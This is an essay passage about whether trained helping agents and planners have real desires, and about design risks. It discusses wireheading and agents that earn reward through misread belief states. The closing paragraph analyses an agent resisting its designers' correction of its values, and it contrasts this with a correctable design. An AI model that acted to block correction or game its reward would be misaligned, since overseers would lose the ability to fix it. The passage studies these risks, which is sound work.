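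On a third view, these machines have no ultimate desires, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are egoists or altruists. The standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties ultimate desires to practical reasoning, and a small neural network that turns energy levels into probabilities of eating and passing doesn't obviously reason. Its help may be more like the habits that Gęsiarz and Crockett describe. Sanyal says his results are not a claim about empathy or altruism.

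The corridor with five positions can be used to test this for one of the trained agents. The Possessor observes its own position, whether it is carrying food and, in some conditions, the Partner's energy. It doesn't observe the Partner's position, because the Partner is always at the left end. If an experimenter moved the Partner to the middle, a trained Possessor would presumably keep carrying food to the left end. Sanyal's planner simulates the results of its actions, so it would go to the partner's new position if its model included that position.

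The third view therefore seems right about the simplest trained agents and less convincing about planners. A planner that picks out a state of its partner, finds a new way to bring it about when the old way fails, and rejects easier substitutes does much of what we mean by wanting something. It might do all this without feeling anything, and then it wouldn't have empathic concern in Batson's sense. But the standard account of ultimate desires doesn't mention feelings, so their absence wouldn't by itself settle the question.

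### What designers could change

If designers want a machine that doesn't look away, the most direct change is to calculate the partner's part of the drive from a belief about the partner that persists when the signal stops and changes only when the machine has evidence that the partner has eaten. They could also train agents with tempting escapes available, and calculate the reward so that escaping doesn't increase it. Otherwise, the machine won't face the choice between helping the partner and only improving the reading until it is in use.

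Basing a machine's goals on its beliefs has its own risks. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends calculating an agent's goals from its model of the world, but notes that an inaccurate model can lead to much simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the machine's beliefs correctly, or the machine may get its reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

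A machine that responds to a partner's real need also has to deal with partners who exaggerate. Byrnes notes that if I care about your well-being, you can manipulate me with the emotions you project. A gauge planner's only defence is to look away. A world planner at least has a reason to find out whether the hunger is real, since giving food to a satisfied partner leaves the planner with less and does little good.

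The hardest choice is what the machine should do about changes to its own *w*. An agent that judges the future by its present *w*, and foresees how a different *w* would change its later behaviour, has a reason to keep *w* as it is. It would refuse to dull its own concern, as most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, but it would also have a reason to stop its designers from correcting a *w* they had set too high. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, an agent that plans as though its reward function would never change. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to alter its *w* or to stop its designers from altering it. Such a machine would be easier to correct, but it would do nothing to stop someone from making it indifferent to its partner.
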